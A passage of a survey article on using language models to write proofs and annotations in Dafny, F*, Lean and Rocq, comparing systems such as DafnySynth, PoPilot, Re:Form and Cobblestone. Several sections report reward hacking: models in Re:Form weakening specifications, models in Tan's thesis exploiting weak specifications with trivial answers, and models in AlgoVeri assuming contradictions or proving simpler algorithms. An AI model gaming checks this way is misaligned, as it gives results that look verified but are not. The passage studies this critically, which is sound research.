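method WholeRoot(n: nat) returns (root: nat)
  ensures root * root <= n
  ensures n < (root + 1) * (root + 1)
{
  root := 0;
  while (root + 1) * (root + 1) <= n {
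    root := root + 1;
  }
}
```

If `n` is 10, `root` counts up to 3 and stops, because 4² is more than 10. The loop condition is false when the loop ends, so Dafny can prove the second postcondition. To prove the first, it needs the missing line, `invariant root * root <= n`.

dafny-annotator searches for such lines in rounds. In each round it does the following:

1. It shows the model the current program and asks for five candidate annotations.
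2. It tries each candidate in every position that the syntax allows, so an invariant goes on each loop in turn and an assertion goes after each statement.
3. It keeps the first candidate that Dafny can prove, even if the method as a whole still fails. If Dafny accepts none of them, the program stays as it was.

The search stops when the method verifies, or after five rounds. Mugnier and colleagues had found that much of GPT-4o's difficulty lay in working out where the missing assertion belonged. Here the search finds the position by brute force, running the verifier with each candidate assertion at each position. Five candidates for a method with ten statements can take 50 verifier runs per round, which Poesia and colleagues ran in parallel on 30 processor cores.

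The procedure is greedy (it never undoes a choice), which has two drawbacks. First, Dafny accepts any annotation it can prove, even one the proof doesn't need. `invariant root >= 0` is always true in the method above, but accepting it would waste one of the five rounds. Second, some invariants can be proved only together. Suppose `x` and `y` both start at 5 and a loop keeps swapping them. Dafny can prove that `x == 5` still holds after a swap only if it can also assume `y == 5`, and vice versa. It would reject either invariant alone, so the search can succeed only if the model puts both into one annotation.

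The tool also can't write lemmas. Poesia and colleagues note that many of the test programs already contain the lemmas they need, which a developer would normally have to write.

### Ten dollars' worth of synthetic programs

To get more training data, Poesia and colleagues had GPT-4o write Dafny programs. The process starts with an idea in English, such as checking whether a number is a perfect square. GPT-4o turns the idea into a program, adds annotations if Dafny can't prove it, and later extends some programs with new methods. Dafny checks the result at each step.

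In the perfect-square example, the program tries `k` = 0, 1, 2 and so on. GPT-4o had to add an invariant and an assertion to its first version. The assertion is that no number below `k` squares to `n`. This almost repeats an invariant already in the program, but Dafny can't finish the proof without it.

The resulting collection, DafnySynth, cost $10 in OpenAI fees. It has 699 programs with 923 distinct annotations, most of them loop invariants. Only 46 of the programs verify completely. In the others, Dafny proved every annotation but not every postcondition, so some of the annotations may be true but no help in proving the postconditions.

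Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Code Llama 7B (the B stands for billion parameters), on different mixtures of this data and human-written programs. They used a larger collection of 1,326 programs, also called DafnyBench, and set aside 326 for testing. Of these, 243 still verified without their annotations, so they left them out. The table shows how many of the remaining 83 programs each model solved.

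| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13 (15.7%) | 5 (6.0%) |
| Half of the 1,000 human-written programs | 17 (20.5%) | 24 (28.9%) |
| All 1,000 human-written programs | 13 (15.7%) | 33 (39.8%) |
| DafnySynth only | 23 (27.7%) | 17 (20.5%) |
| All 1,000 programs and DafnySynth | 42 (50.6%) | 33 (39.8%) |

The best result was 42 programs solved, compared with 13 for Llama without fine-tuning, and that difference is too large to be luck. Every fine-tuning run had the same number of training steps, so the larger datasets didn't benefit from more computation.

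The reasons for the improvement are less clear. DafnySynth alone took Llama only to 27.7%, though the blog post presents the jump from 15.7% to 50.6% as the effect of synthetic data. Training on all the human-written programs alone didn't help Llama at all. The 20.5% that the paper and the blog post quote for human-written data comes from training on half of them, and it is only four programs more than Llama solved without training. Code Llama, by contrast, learned a lot from the human-written programs, and adding DafnySynth to the full set made no difference. Poesia and colleagues point out the break in Llama's pattern but don't explain it, and they give a single result for each mixture. We can safely conclude that a few thousand examples can make a small model much better at this task, but we can't tell from these results which examples matter.

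### Learning from a larger model's mistakes

Banerjee and colleagues also trained small models for use in DafnyPro, the system with the eight hints. They ran DafnyPro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paired each failed attempt with annotations that verify, which gave them 31,000 training examples. Training a small model on the output of a larger one is called distillation.

Some of the examples also teach the model to read error messages. For example, when Dafny reports that it can't prove an invariant on entry to a loop, a program turns the message into a plain-language explanation that suggests what to do. The small model learns to write such explanations.

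The DafnyPro paper reports fine-tuning two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, and testing them on 197 DafnyBench programs. The training data excluded these programs and all attempts on them. With five attempts per program and DafnyPro's hints and checks, the 7B model verified 68% of the programs and the 14B model 69.5%, which the abstract rounds to 70%. Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's first-attempt result by 23% and the 14B model's by 13%.

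The 69.5% comes from two versions of the 14B model used together. Banerjee and colleagues trained one with the error explanations and one without. The version with explanations did slightly worse on the first attempt but was ahead after five, so training on the explanations seems to have helped it use feedback. For the combined result, they used the version without explanations for the first three attempts and the other for the last two. If they chose this split after seeing the test results, the 69.5% is biased slightly upward. In any case, it is only three more of the 197 programs than the 7B model solved, so the test gives no real evidence that doubling the model's size helped.

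### Why 50.6% and 68% are not comparable

Banerjee and colleagues write that their 7B model surpasses the fine-tuned Llama, which scored 50%, but the two models' percentages have different denominators. Poesia and colleagues counted only programs that need annotations. Banerjee and colleagues describe their 197 programs only as a held-out part of DafnyBench, and about 27% of DafnyBench verifies without annotations.

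If the 197 programs have the same share, about 53 of them needed no help. The 7B model verified 134 programs, so it solved about 81 of the 144 that did need help:

(68 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9) = 56%

The same correction gives 58% for the 14B pair. But if all 70 damaged files that Banerjee and colleagues repaired verify without help, the baseline rises to about 36% and the 7B model's corrected figure falls to 50%, the same as Llama's.

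So the 17-point gap shrinks to between zero and six points. With only 83 programs, Llama's true success rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. Llama also wrote single annotations without seeing an error message, while Qwen rewrote whole programs with hints, error messages and automatic removal of bad invariants. These figures can't show which training method was better.

### Repairing proofs in F*

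The cleanest comparison between a small trained model and larger ones comes from work on F*. In *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o*, Zhang, Wang and Sun (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to produce PoPilot. F* types can state properties of a program, so a type serves as the claim and the code that fits it serves as the proof. PoPilot receives a type and the relevant definitions from the same project, and must write the code.

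Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same 1,000 held-out problems from real projects. Each model had five attempts at each problem. If all five failed, it had five more attempts to repair one of its own wrong answers.

| Model | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not public | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before fine-tuning | 14 billion | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 billion | 26.9% |
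| PoPilot | 14 billion | 39.4% |

Without fine-tuning, model size made hardly any difference. Fine-tuning added 15 points, and tests of several data mixtures show roughly where they came from. Training on 30,000 definitions that people had written for existing projects added 7.3 points. Including 30,000 new definitions written by language models added another 2.7, and including examples of repairs added 4.3. A large mixture of simpler F* exercises and code in other languages added the last 0.7, which is seven problems and could be chance.

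Some of the repair examples were correct proofs that a program had damaged at random, for example by deleting a branch. The others were wrong answers written by language models, paired with correct ones. Training on the random damage lowered the share of problems successfully repaired from 2.2% to 0.7%, while training on the real mistakes raised it to 4.2%. This fits what Banerjee and colleagues found with explained errors, and suggests that a model learns to fix proofs from the sort of mistakes it will make itself.

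Two things limit what PoPilot's lead shows. First, the 1,000 test problems are a random sample, so the training data probably included other definitions from the same projects. This could have given PoPilot an advantage, because Hellendoorn and colleagues found that much of the repetition in proofs is local to a project, and the larger models had no such training. Second, GPT-4o is a 2024 model. Zhang and colleagues showed that a little specialised training beat a lot of general training in a language that the large models of the time handled poorly.

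### Rewards from the verifier

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate the answers in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A verifier can score the answers automatically, so nobody has to supply a correct annotation.

Two projects have tried this with Dafny, and both used a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward r becomes

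(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers verifies and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful answer then scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If all four fail or all four succeed, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Scarce data therefore also hurts reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then k independent answers include both a success and a failure with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. For four answers, that is 88% when p is 50% but only 8% when p is 2%, so of a thousand problems, only those at the edge of the model's ability are of much use.

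### Re:Form

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models received only code and had to write the specification as well as the invariants and other annotations, so the results cover more than routine steps.

Almost all of Yan and colleagues' data is synthetic. They searched the internet for Dafny code and found only about 1,200 usable samples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest by translating Python programs into Dafny and writing specifications for them, with up to ten rounds to repair whatever Dafny rejected. The researchers then fine-tuned their models on 3,000 examples and used 4,500 more for reinforcement learning.

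A model that writes its own specification can earn a reward for verification by writing a weak one. For example, if a method returns the larger of `a` and `b`, Dafny will verify the postcondition `r >= a`, but a method that always returned `a` would satisfy it too. When the models were rewarded for verification, more of their programs verified, but their specifications got steadily weaker.

Yan and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward that a model gets only if Dafny can prove that its specification is at least as strong as Claude's. The model's preconditions must allow every input that Claude's allow, and its postconditions must imply Claude's. For the method above, `r >= a` doesn't imply `r >= b`, so that specification doesn't get the added reward. With the new reward, slightly fewer programs were verified, but the specifications stopped getting weaker.

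The hardest test, DafnyComp, joins several functions from programming exercises into a chain, so the specification of the whole has to fit every function in it. The 14B model verified 42 of 300 such programs (14.0%) in a single attempt, compared with 25 (8.3%) for the same model before reinforcement learning. On the stricter measure, which requires a specification at least as strong as the reference, the rates were 7.7% and 4.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written the training data, verified 2.7% in one attempt, and the other large models verified almost none.

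The comparison with Claude overstates the gap. Claude had no examples of the task and only one attempt, so its 2.7% measures how often it got everything right the first time. The benchmark contains only programs that a pipeline of large models had already verified, with up to ten rounds of repair. The gain from 8.3% to 14.0% is better evidence because it compares a model with itself, but the improved model still fails about six programs out of seven.

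### Exploited specifications at MIT

Max Tan's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026), applied reinforcement learning to a different task, in which the model had to write both the code and its annotations for a fixed specification. Tan began with Qwen2.5-7B and 618 training problems, which other researchers had translated from programming exercises. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise.

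The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Because the reward includes partial credit, a 58.1% average means that Dafny accepted between 53% and 58% of the answers. Tan read some of the answers and found that many of the successes were not genuine.

One problem, Cowbell Packing, had only one postcondition, that the result isn't negative, and the model answered `result := 0;`. Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a function that computes this area, `RemainingFarmArea`, and the postcondition required the result to equal the function's output. The model's answer just called that function.

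Both answers passed Tan's checks, which rejected any program that changed its specification or switched off verification. Tan calls the behaviour "specification hacking", though the fault lies in the problems. Tan looked closely at only five of the held-out problems, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from answers like these.

For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a larger set of 2,334 problems on how faithful, revealing and difficult their specifications were, and kept 1,149. Progress was much slower, with the average reward on held-out problems rising from 0.3% to 24.7% and then falling to 9.7%. Because a program that compiles but doesn't verify earns 10%, the average could be 9.7% even if no answers verified.

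Tan then trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, giving it Dafny's error messages and up to four attempts per problem, with a smaller reward for later successes. The share of held-out problems it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis abstract gives the gain as "from 9.7% to 31.1%", but 9.7% is the 7B model's average reward for one attempt, so 5.4% is the right starting point.

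The model mostly learned how to write an acceptable file. At first, only about 30% of its attempts were in the format that Tan's system required, but by the end almost all were. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share that verified rose only to about 10%.

The model hardly learned to repair proofs. Its first attempt failed in 558 of 800 logged training runs, and it recovered in only 14 of those. In more than half of the failures, it discarded most of its work and submitted an empty or nearly empty answer. In one case, it wrote a sensible loop, then deleted everything when Dafny couldn't prove the loop's invariant on entry.

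One of the rare recoveries shows the kind of step that was missing. The postcondition was `is_max(max, a, n)`, which says that `max` is the largest of the first `n` elements. On the fourth attempt, the model replaced an invariant about `is_max` with two facts, that `max` occurs among the elements checked so far and that none of them is larger. Spelling out a definition like this is one of the most common routine steps in Dafny.

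As a remedy, Tan proposes training on pairs of failed and corrected proofs. Banerjee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had already done something similar, with some success. An example of a repair shows the model which line to change, whereas a reward at the end indicates only that the answer failed.

### What larger models pass on

Synthetic data mainly saves human time. Misu and colleagues needed over four hours per program, while each of the 923 annotations in DafnySynth cost about one cent. Synthetic data also makes up, at least in part, for an unreliable teacher model. The verifier rejects false annotations, so GPT-4o can write several bad ones for every good one and still produce a clean collection.

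But the verifier doesn't check whether an annotation is useful or a specification is worth proving. Re:Form's models had to match specifications that Claude had written, so a weak answer was enough when the specification was weak. Tan's problems had the same flaw. Large models also tend to pass on some bad habits. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs in Lean contain many unnecessary intermediate claims, and a small model trained on such proofs would probably write them too.

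Filtering by the verifier also removes hard problems. Re:Form's pipeline dropped any program that Claude couldn't get Dafny to verify, and Zhang and colleagues found that their method of generating new definitions worked for simple ones but struggled with long ones. The training data therefore has the most examples of steps that the teacher handles easily. This matters less for routine steps than for mathematics, because many routine steps are short. But the student still gets few examples of the steps its teacher misses, such as the sequence equalities that the models in DAISY failed on.

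A small model can still outperform a model that helped generate its training data. PoPilot was trained partly on the output of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it solved 39.4% of the F* problems, compared with 26.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In Re:Form, reinforcement learning led the model to write specifications that appeared nowhere in the training data. For a test program that multiplies every number in a list by a factor, the trained model stated exactly what each output must be. The version without reinforcement learning never did so in 128 attempts.

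### Small and large models side by side

Small models do worse than large ones on the same Dafny benchmark. DafnyPro verified 86.2% of DafnyBench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 68% to 69.5% of the held-out part with the small models. Corrected for programs that need no help, the figures are 81% for Claude and 56% to 58% for the small models. Claude had more attempts, which exaggerates the difference, but the small models had the advantage of training on other programs from the same benchmark.

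The gap has probably grown since, as Claude Opus 4.7 now scores 95.4% on part of DafnyBench. Small models beat large ones in F* and on DafnyComp, but the large models dated from 2024 or 2025 and had either little relevant training or only one attempt. Newer large models can quickly eliminate that sort of advantage. Li and colleagues found that upgrading from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was trained for their task, removed much of the bad syntax that had spoiled their generated Dafny code.

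Cost is the usual argument for small models. Banerjee and colleagues give it as their reason for training them but report no prices or running times, so a reader can't work out what a verified program costs with a small or a large model. The compute needed for training varies widely. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned on a single graphics processor (GPU). Yan and colleagues' reinforcement learning took 16 GPUs for 11 hours for the 0.5B model and 64 GPUs for 36 hours for the 14B model, or about 180 and 2,300 GPU-hours. They saw no clear benefit from going on to 32B. Reinforcement learning also requires many calls to the verifier, and Tan's first run alone called Dafny about 200,000 times.

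## Results in proof assistants and other verifiers

Nearly all the results so far come from Dafny and F*, where an SMT solver does most of the proving and a model only has to help when the solver gets stuck. Lean and Rocq also have automatic tactics, but these run only when a proof calls them. The model has to choose a tactic at each step and often give the exact name of a lemma, so a step can fail because the name is wrong even if the reasoning is right.

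### One fact in Dafny and in Lean

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, print the same small search program with its proof in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The program looks through a sorted list for the first element that is at least as large as a target. Suppose the element at position `i` is large enough. Then every later element is too, because the list is sorted. In Dafny, with a variable renamed, one line covers this:

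```
assert forall j :: i <= j < |s| ==> s[j] >= target;
```

The solver works out the reason on its own. In Lean the proof has to give the reason, and with shorter names it looks like this:

```
intro j hj
if same : i = j then
  rw [← same]
  exact found
else
  have before : i < j := by omega
  have order := sorted i j ⟨before, hj.2⟩
  exact Int.le_trans found order
```

The first line takes an arbitrary position `j` and gives the name `hj` to the assumption that `j` is at or after `i` and inside the list. `found` is the fact that the element at `i` is large enough. The proof then splits into two cases, because the Lean definition of "sorted" compares two positions only if the first comes strictly before the second. If `j` equals `i`, the proof replaces `j` with `i` and uses `found`. Otherwise `omega`, an automatic tactic for whole-number arithmetic, proves that `i` is less than `j`, and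 the next line applies sortedness to the two positions. The last line uses `Int.le_trans`, the library rule that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z.

Verus also uses a solver, but its proof is longer than Dafny's. The program's positions are machine integers, so the proof first converts them to mathematical integers. It then states `seq[low_idx] <= seq[k]` for an arbitrary later position `k`, which fires the trigger for sortedness.

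### The same algorithms in three languages

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, AlgoVeri, has 77 textbook algorithms, from sorting and heaps to maximum flow. Experts wrote equivalent specifications for each algorithm by hand in all three languages. A model receives the specification and a description and has to write both the program and its proof, which is a larger task than restoring deleted annotations.

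Earlier comparisons between languages are hard to interpret. In the benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published in 2025, models solved over 80% of the Dafny tasks and 40% of the Verus tasks, but the tasks were not equally hard. One problem asks for the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of elements, in order but not necessarily adjacent, in which each is larger than the one before. The Lean version requires the correct length, but the Dafny and Verus versions only require an answer between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

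The first number in the table is the percentage of AlgoVeri's problems for which the verifier accepted the model's program. The second is the percentage for which a language model judge also found that the program used the requested algorithm and did not cheat. In each round after the first, the model being tested sees the error messages from its previous attempt.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
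|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, one run of 8 rounds | 49, 43 | 14, 12 | 23, 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one run of 15 rounds | 56, 40 | 26, 25 | 9, 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one run of 15 rounds | 21, 14 | 8, 7 | 13, 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44, 29 | 13, 10 | 26, 14 |

Every model in the table did best in Dafny, but the order of Verus and Lean is less clear. The steady fall from Dafny to Verus to Lean described in the abstract comes from Gemini's results. GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in Verus and Lean according to the judge, and the verifier accepted more of its Lean answers. The numbers are also small, since 8% of 77 problems is six.

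The judge rejected half of the Lean answers from GPT-5.3 Codex that had passed the verifier. Models sometimes cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Sometimes they verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A correct proof about a simpler algorithm still shows that the model can write proof steps, so the best figure for that ability lies somewhere between the share of answers that passed the verifier and the share that also passed the judge.

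The way Zhao and colleagues matched the specifications may also have lowered Lean's scores. They avoided recursive definitions to keep the three versions alike, and they concede that the resulting specifications can be unnatural in Lean. Lean users would normally choose definitions that the library already has lemmas about.

### What the repair rounds go into

Zhao and colleagues sorted Gemini's failures by type in each round. They counted a failure as a failed proof only if the program had no syntax or type errors.

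In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on the invariants and assertions that make up the proof. In Verus, syntax and type errors were still common after 15 rounds. Verus programs are Rust code with verification conditions inside macros, so a model has to follow the rules of both, and it has little Verus code to learn from. In Lean, many failures came from using lemmas that don't exist, and many others from misapplying real lemmas and tactics. The error categories don't match exactly across the languages, because Zhao and colleagues counted Lean's type mismatches as failed proofs.

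Zhao and colleagues also tested whether repair is a good use of computing time. The same computing budget allows either 150 separate first attempts or ten chains of 15 attempts in which each attempt responds to the last error. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repair was not clearly better than fresh attempts in any of the three languages, and long chains were often worse. Its success rate with repair stopped rising after about three rounds. They suggest that the model uses an error message as extra context for a new attempt and doesn't really revise the old one.

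They conclude that repair is inefficient for current open models, but this comparison covers only one such model. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, which they take as a sign that stronger models benefit from feedback. But without a comparison to the same number of fresh attempts by Gemini, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the error messages.

Training may improve a model's ability to repair proofs. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, an open Lean prover trained to correct its own mistakes, solved 57 problems within 32 attempts on PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition. According to *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a newer open prover that starts afresh each time solved 48. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair, but it fits the finding in F* that training on real mistakes improves repair.

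### Competition problems with an empty proof

MiniF2F is a widely used collection of 488 mathematics problems from competitions and courses, written for proof assistants. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, translated it into Dafny and first tried every problem with an empty proof. Dafny verified 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%) this way.

One problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor. A person can subtract the second from the first to get 7n + 1, then subtract twice that from 14n + 3 to get 1, so any common factor must divide 1. A Lean proof by Seed-Prover, a specialised AI system, takes the same route but needs over a dozen lines. It has to rewrite 21n + 4 into the exact form that the lemma `Nat.gcd_add_mul_left_left` expects, apply the lemma, swap the two numbers, and then do the same for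 14n + 3.

Lean can also do a lot automatically. Its `grind` tactic, which combines simplification, case splitting and arithmetic, solved 79 of the test problems. Dafny solved 67 of those 79 and 28 others. The two kinds of tool therefore differ less than the Olympiad example suggests, as long as the model calls `grind` when appropriate.

Bakšys and colleagues then gave eight general-purpose models four attempts at each problem, with three rounds of corrections per attempt. The last column of this table leaves out the 95 problems that needed no help.

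| Model | Verified | Of the 149 that needed help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 (62.7%) | 58 (39%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 136 (55.7%) | 41 (28%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 119 (48.8%) | 24 (16%) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 111 (45.5%) | 16 (11%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 106 (43.4%) | 11 (7%) |

The weakest model's overall score was about two thirds of that of Opus, the strongest model, but Opus solved five times as many of the problems that required work from the model.

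Some of those problems needed a real idea. One asks for a proof that a²(b+c−a) + b²(c+a−b) + c²(a+b−c) ≤ 3abc if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that twice the difference between the two sides is

(a−b)²(a+b−c) + (b−c)²(b+c−a) + (c−a)²(c+a−b)

No term here can be negative, because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. The model stated and proved this identity as a lemma, and the solver could then finish the proof from it.

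In another problem, p and q are primes between 4 and 18, and the claim is that pq − (p+q) is never 194. If it were, (p−1)(q−1) would be 195, which is impossible because both factors are even and 195 is odd. Qwen 3 Coder 30B wrote only that 195 is odd and that 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16 are even. Those are all the values that p−1 and q−1 can take, but the model left out p−1, q−1 and the factorisation, so the solver had to do the algebra.

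This division of work seems sensible, but it requires the model to know what the solver can do, and Bakšys and colleagues found that models judge this badly. Small changes, such as reordering assertions, could also make a correct argument fail. Some of the smaller models confused Dafny's syntax with Lean's.

Dafny's baseline rests partly on assumptions. Bakšys and colleagues wrote a definitions file that states the basic properties of functions such as logarithms and greatest common divisors without proving them. Of the 201 problems that verified with an empty proof across both halves of the collection, 142 still verified without this file. The Olympiad problem above is among the 59 that did not, since it needs the greatest common divisor. Bakšys and colleagues also added lemmas to a small library after looking at failed proof attempts, which probably helped the models more on these problems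 than it would on new ones.

### A search with no language model

If routine steps come in a few kinds, an ordinary program might find them by trying each kind in turn. ProofSaX does this for Dafny proofs about distributed systems, where several computers must stay in agreement. It splits a failing proof into smaller cases, then searches for annotations that might help each case (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026, *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration*).

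Their introductory example is a library in which each patron may have at most one book. The proof has to show that no loan or return can break this rule. Dafny fails until someone adds this line:

```
var trigger := HasAtMostOneBook(s, name);
```

Here `s` is the state of the library before the loan or return. The proof never uses the value this line stores. The line is there to mention the rule for the old state and this patron, so that the solver applies the rule there. ProofSaX generates only expressions that match some trigger, since others would not affect the solver, and tries the simplest first. It can also call an existing lemma or reveal a definition that the author had hidden from the solver to keep it fast.

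Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos deleted single annotations from published proofs and kept the 103 cases in which the proof then failed. ProofSaX repaired 86 of them (83%). Lemma calls helped in 42 cases, revealing definitions helped in 38, and triggers helped in only nine. The search took between one minute and two hours on ten machines that could check 200 candidate proofs at once.

That is close to the 86% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on single missing assertions in the DAISY tests, though the programs and deletions were different. The result suggests that much of this work takes only a short list of moves and a lot of computing power, not an understanding of the proof. ProofSaX did much worse on larger gaps. After several deletions, it repaired 32 of 42 proofs, and this test included only proofs in which it could already restore each annotation when that was the only one missing. Seven of the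 ten failures needed two lemma calls in the same case, which ProofSaX doesn't try because there are too many combinations. When Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos removed every annotation from each of 49 lemmas, it found proofs for eight.

### Keeping the parts that check

Verifying software in a proof assistant takes a lot of work. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, took six person-years, and seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in Isabelle, took 22. The small recurrent networks that Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained on CompCert also proved between 13% and 18% of the theorems in three other Rocq projects, without further training.

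Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also combined the networks with CoqHammer, a tactic that passes a goal to several automatic provers and, if one succeeds, rebuilds the proof in Rocq. CoqHammer alone proved 37 of the CompCert test theorems, and the networks alone proved 97. The two methods used separately proved at most 134 different theorems, but the combination proved 138. So for at least four theorems, the networks' steps must have led to a smaller goal that CoqHammer could prove, although it had failed on the original.

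Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Cobblestone*, build on this effect with a large language model. Their system works as follows:

1. It tries CoqHammer on the theorem.
2. If that fails, it asks the model for four complete proofs.
3. It runs each proof in Rocq. Normally Rocq stops at the first error. Cobblestone instead replaces the failing part of a branch with `admit`, a placeholder for an unproved claim, and goes on to the next branch.
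4. It keeps everything that worked and starts again on the goals behind the placeholders, up to a total of 20 proofs from the model.

One example uses a graph that stores each vertex's neighbours in a lookup table. The function `adj` returns a vertex's set of neighbours, or the empty set if the vertex isn't in the table. The theorem is that if `i` is a neighbour of `j`, then the table has an entry for `j` and that entry contains `i`. A reader would accept this at once, since the empty set has no members.

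CoqHammer failed on the theorem. GPT-4's proof began sensibly by proposing `adj g j` as the entry and splitting the theorem into two claims, that the table holds this entry for `j` and that `i` is in it. Its proofs of both claims were wrong. Cobblestone kept the beginning and tried CoqHammer on each claim, which proved the one about `i`. For the other, GPT-4 wrote a second proof, of which only the first step worked, and CoqHammer finished from there. The result was

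```
intros g i j Hin.
exists (adj g j).
split.
- unfold adj, M.find in *. hammer.
- hammer.
```

GPT-4 chose the entry and where to split, which was enough even though it never wrote a correct proof of any part.

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Cobblestone on four random sets of 100 theorems. The CoqGym set comes from older projects that GPT-4 may have seen in training. The other three sets come from projects on graph colouring, on logic and algebra, and on the busy beaver, a problem about the limits of computation. These projects first appeared after GPT-4's training data ended.

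| Method | CoqGym | Graph colouring | Logic and algebra | Busy beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 30 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| All tools without a large model | 33 | 32 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-4, 20 complete proofs | 25 | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| Cobblestone with GPT-4 | 48 | 38 | 44 | 43 |

Over a quarter of the theorems needed no model at all. Of the 293 that CoqHammer could not prove, Cobblestone proved 69, or 24%.

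Neither the language model nor CoqHammer did well alone. On the first two sets, Cobblestone without CoqHammer proved 25 and 16 theorems, no better than GPT-4 alone. Adding the theorems that CoqHammer can prove by itself raises the totals to 38 and 30, and using CoqHammer on the pieces of a proof raises them to 48 and 38. Starting again on leftover goals helped less. The first pass, which used only four proofs from the model, proved 44 of the 48 theorems and 31 of the 38.

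Kasibatla and colleagues also gave Cobblestone the names of the lemmas that the human proof used. Its scores rose from 48 to 50 and from 38 to 43, so knowing the right lemmas helped a little, at least on the newer project. They looked at 14 of the theorems that Cobblestone still failed to prove. Five had human proofs of at least 20 tactics, while Cobblestone's proofs averaged about ten. Others had proofs that transform the goal many times without splitting it, which leaves no finished branch to keep.

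A run cost $1.25 on average and took about 15 minutes. The models were old by 2026 standards, and results with Claude 3 Opus were about the same as with GPT-4. Rango, which fine-tunes a much smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters and shows it relevant lemmas and similar proofs, also proved 43 of the busy beaver theorems. On logic and algebra it proved 30, compared with Cobblestone's 44.

### Small provers under a larger model

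Wang and colleagues proposed that small specialised models fill in the steps between the main claims. *Hilbert* (2025) describes a Lean system with nearly this design. A large general model, Google's Gemini 2.5, writes an outline that splits a theorem into subgoals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, then tries to prove each subgoal. If it fails, the system checks whether the subgoal is correct. Gemini then attempts a short proof, and if that fails too, the system splits the subgoal further.

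On miniF2F in Lean, the small prover alone solved 61.3% of the problems within four attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash directing the prover, the system solved 96.7%, and with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro it solved 98.4%. Four attempts are a weak baseline for a system that makes many calls per theorem. When the small prover could reason before answering and had 8,192 attempts at each problem, it solved 82.0%. Decomposition therefore adds about 15 points over brute force.

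The small prover closed a significant proportion of the subgoals. The totals show that splitting a theorem into pieces makes many more problems solvable, as it did for Prometheus in Dafny. But because Gemini also proved some subgoals that the small prover had missed, we can't tell from the totals how much of the routine work a 7-billion-parameter model can do.

Small provers have also improved without such help. With 32 attempts per problem, the 4-billion-parameter *Pythagoras-Prover* solved 86.1% of miniF2F, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 2025. The miniF2F problems are whole competition theorems, so solving them requires finding the idea as well as writing the steps.

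MiniF2F is an old and popular test, and scores on newer ones can be far lower. On the Lean problems in *MathAdv* (2026), the best specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 21.9%. That was about twice the 10.6% proved by GPT-5.4, OpenAI's much larger general-purpose model, even though the specialised provers tested were mostly from earlier generations.

Small general models do worse when they have to do every job. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) uses one general model, with no special training, to split a theorem, write the Lean proofs, repair them, and judge whether each piece is mathematically right. With its main model it proved 10 of 23 hard theorems. In a test on four of these, Claude Sonnet proved all four, but the smaller Claude Haiku proved only the two short ones and had not finished the others after 12 hours. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) divides proofs about programs in a similar way,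 but trains its model for the task. The model first writes a main proof that uses helper lemmas with placeholder proofs, then fills in the placeholders.

### Proofs with no library at all

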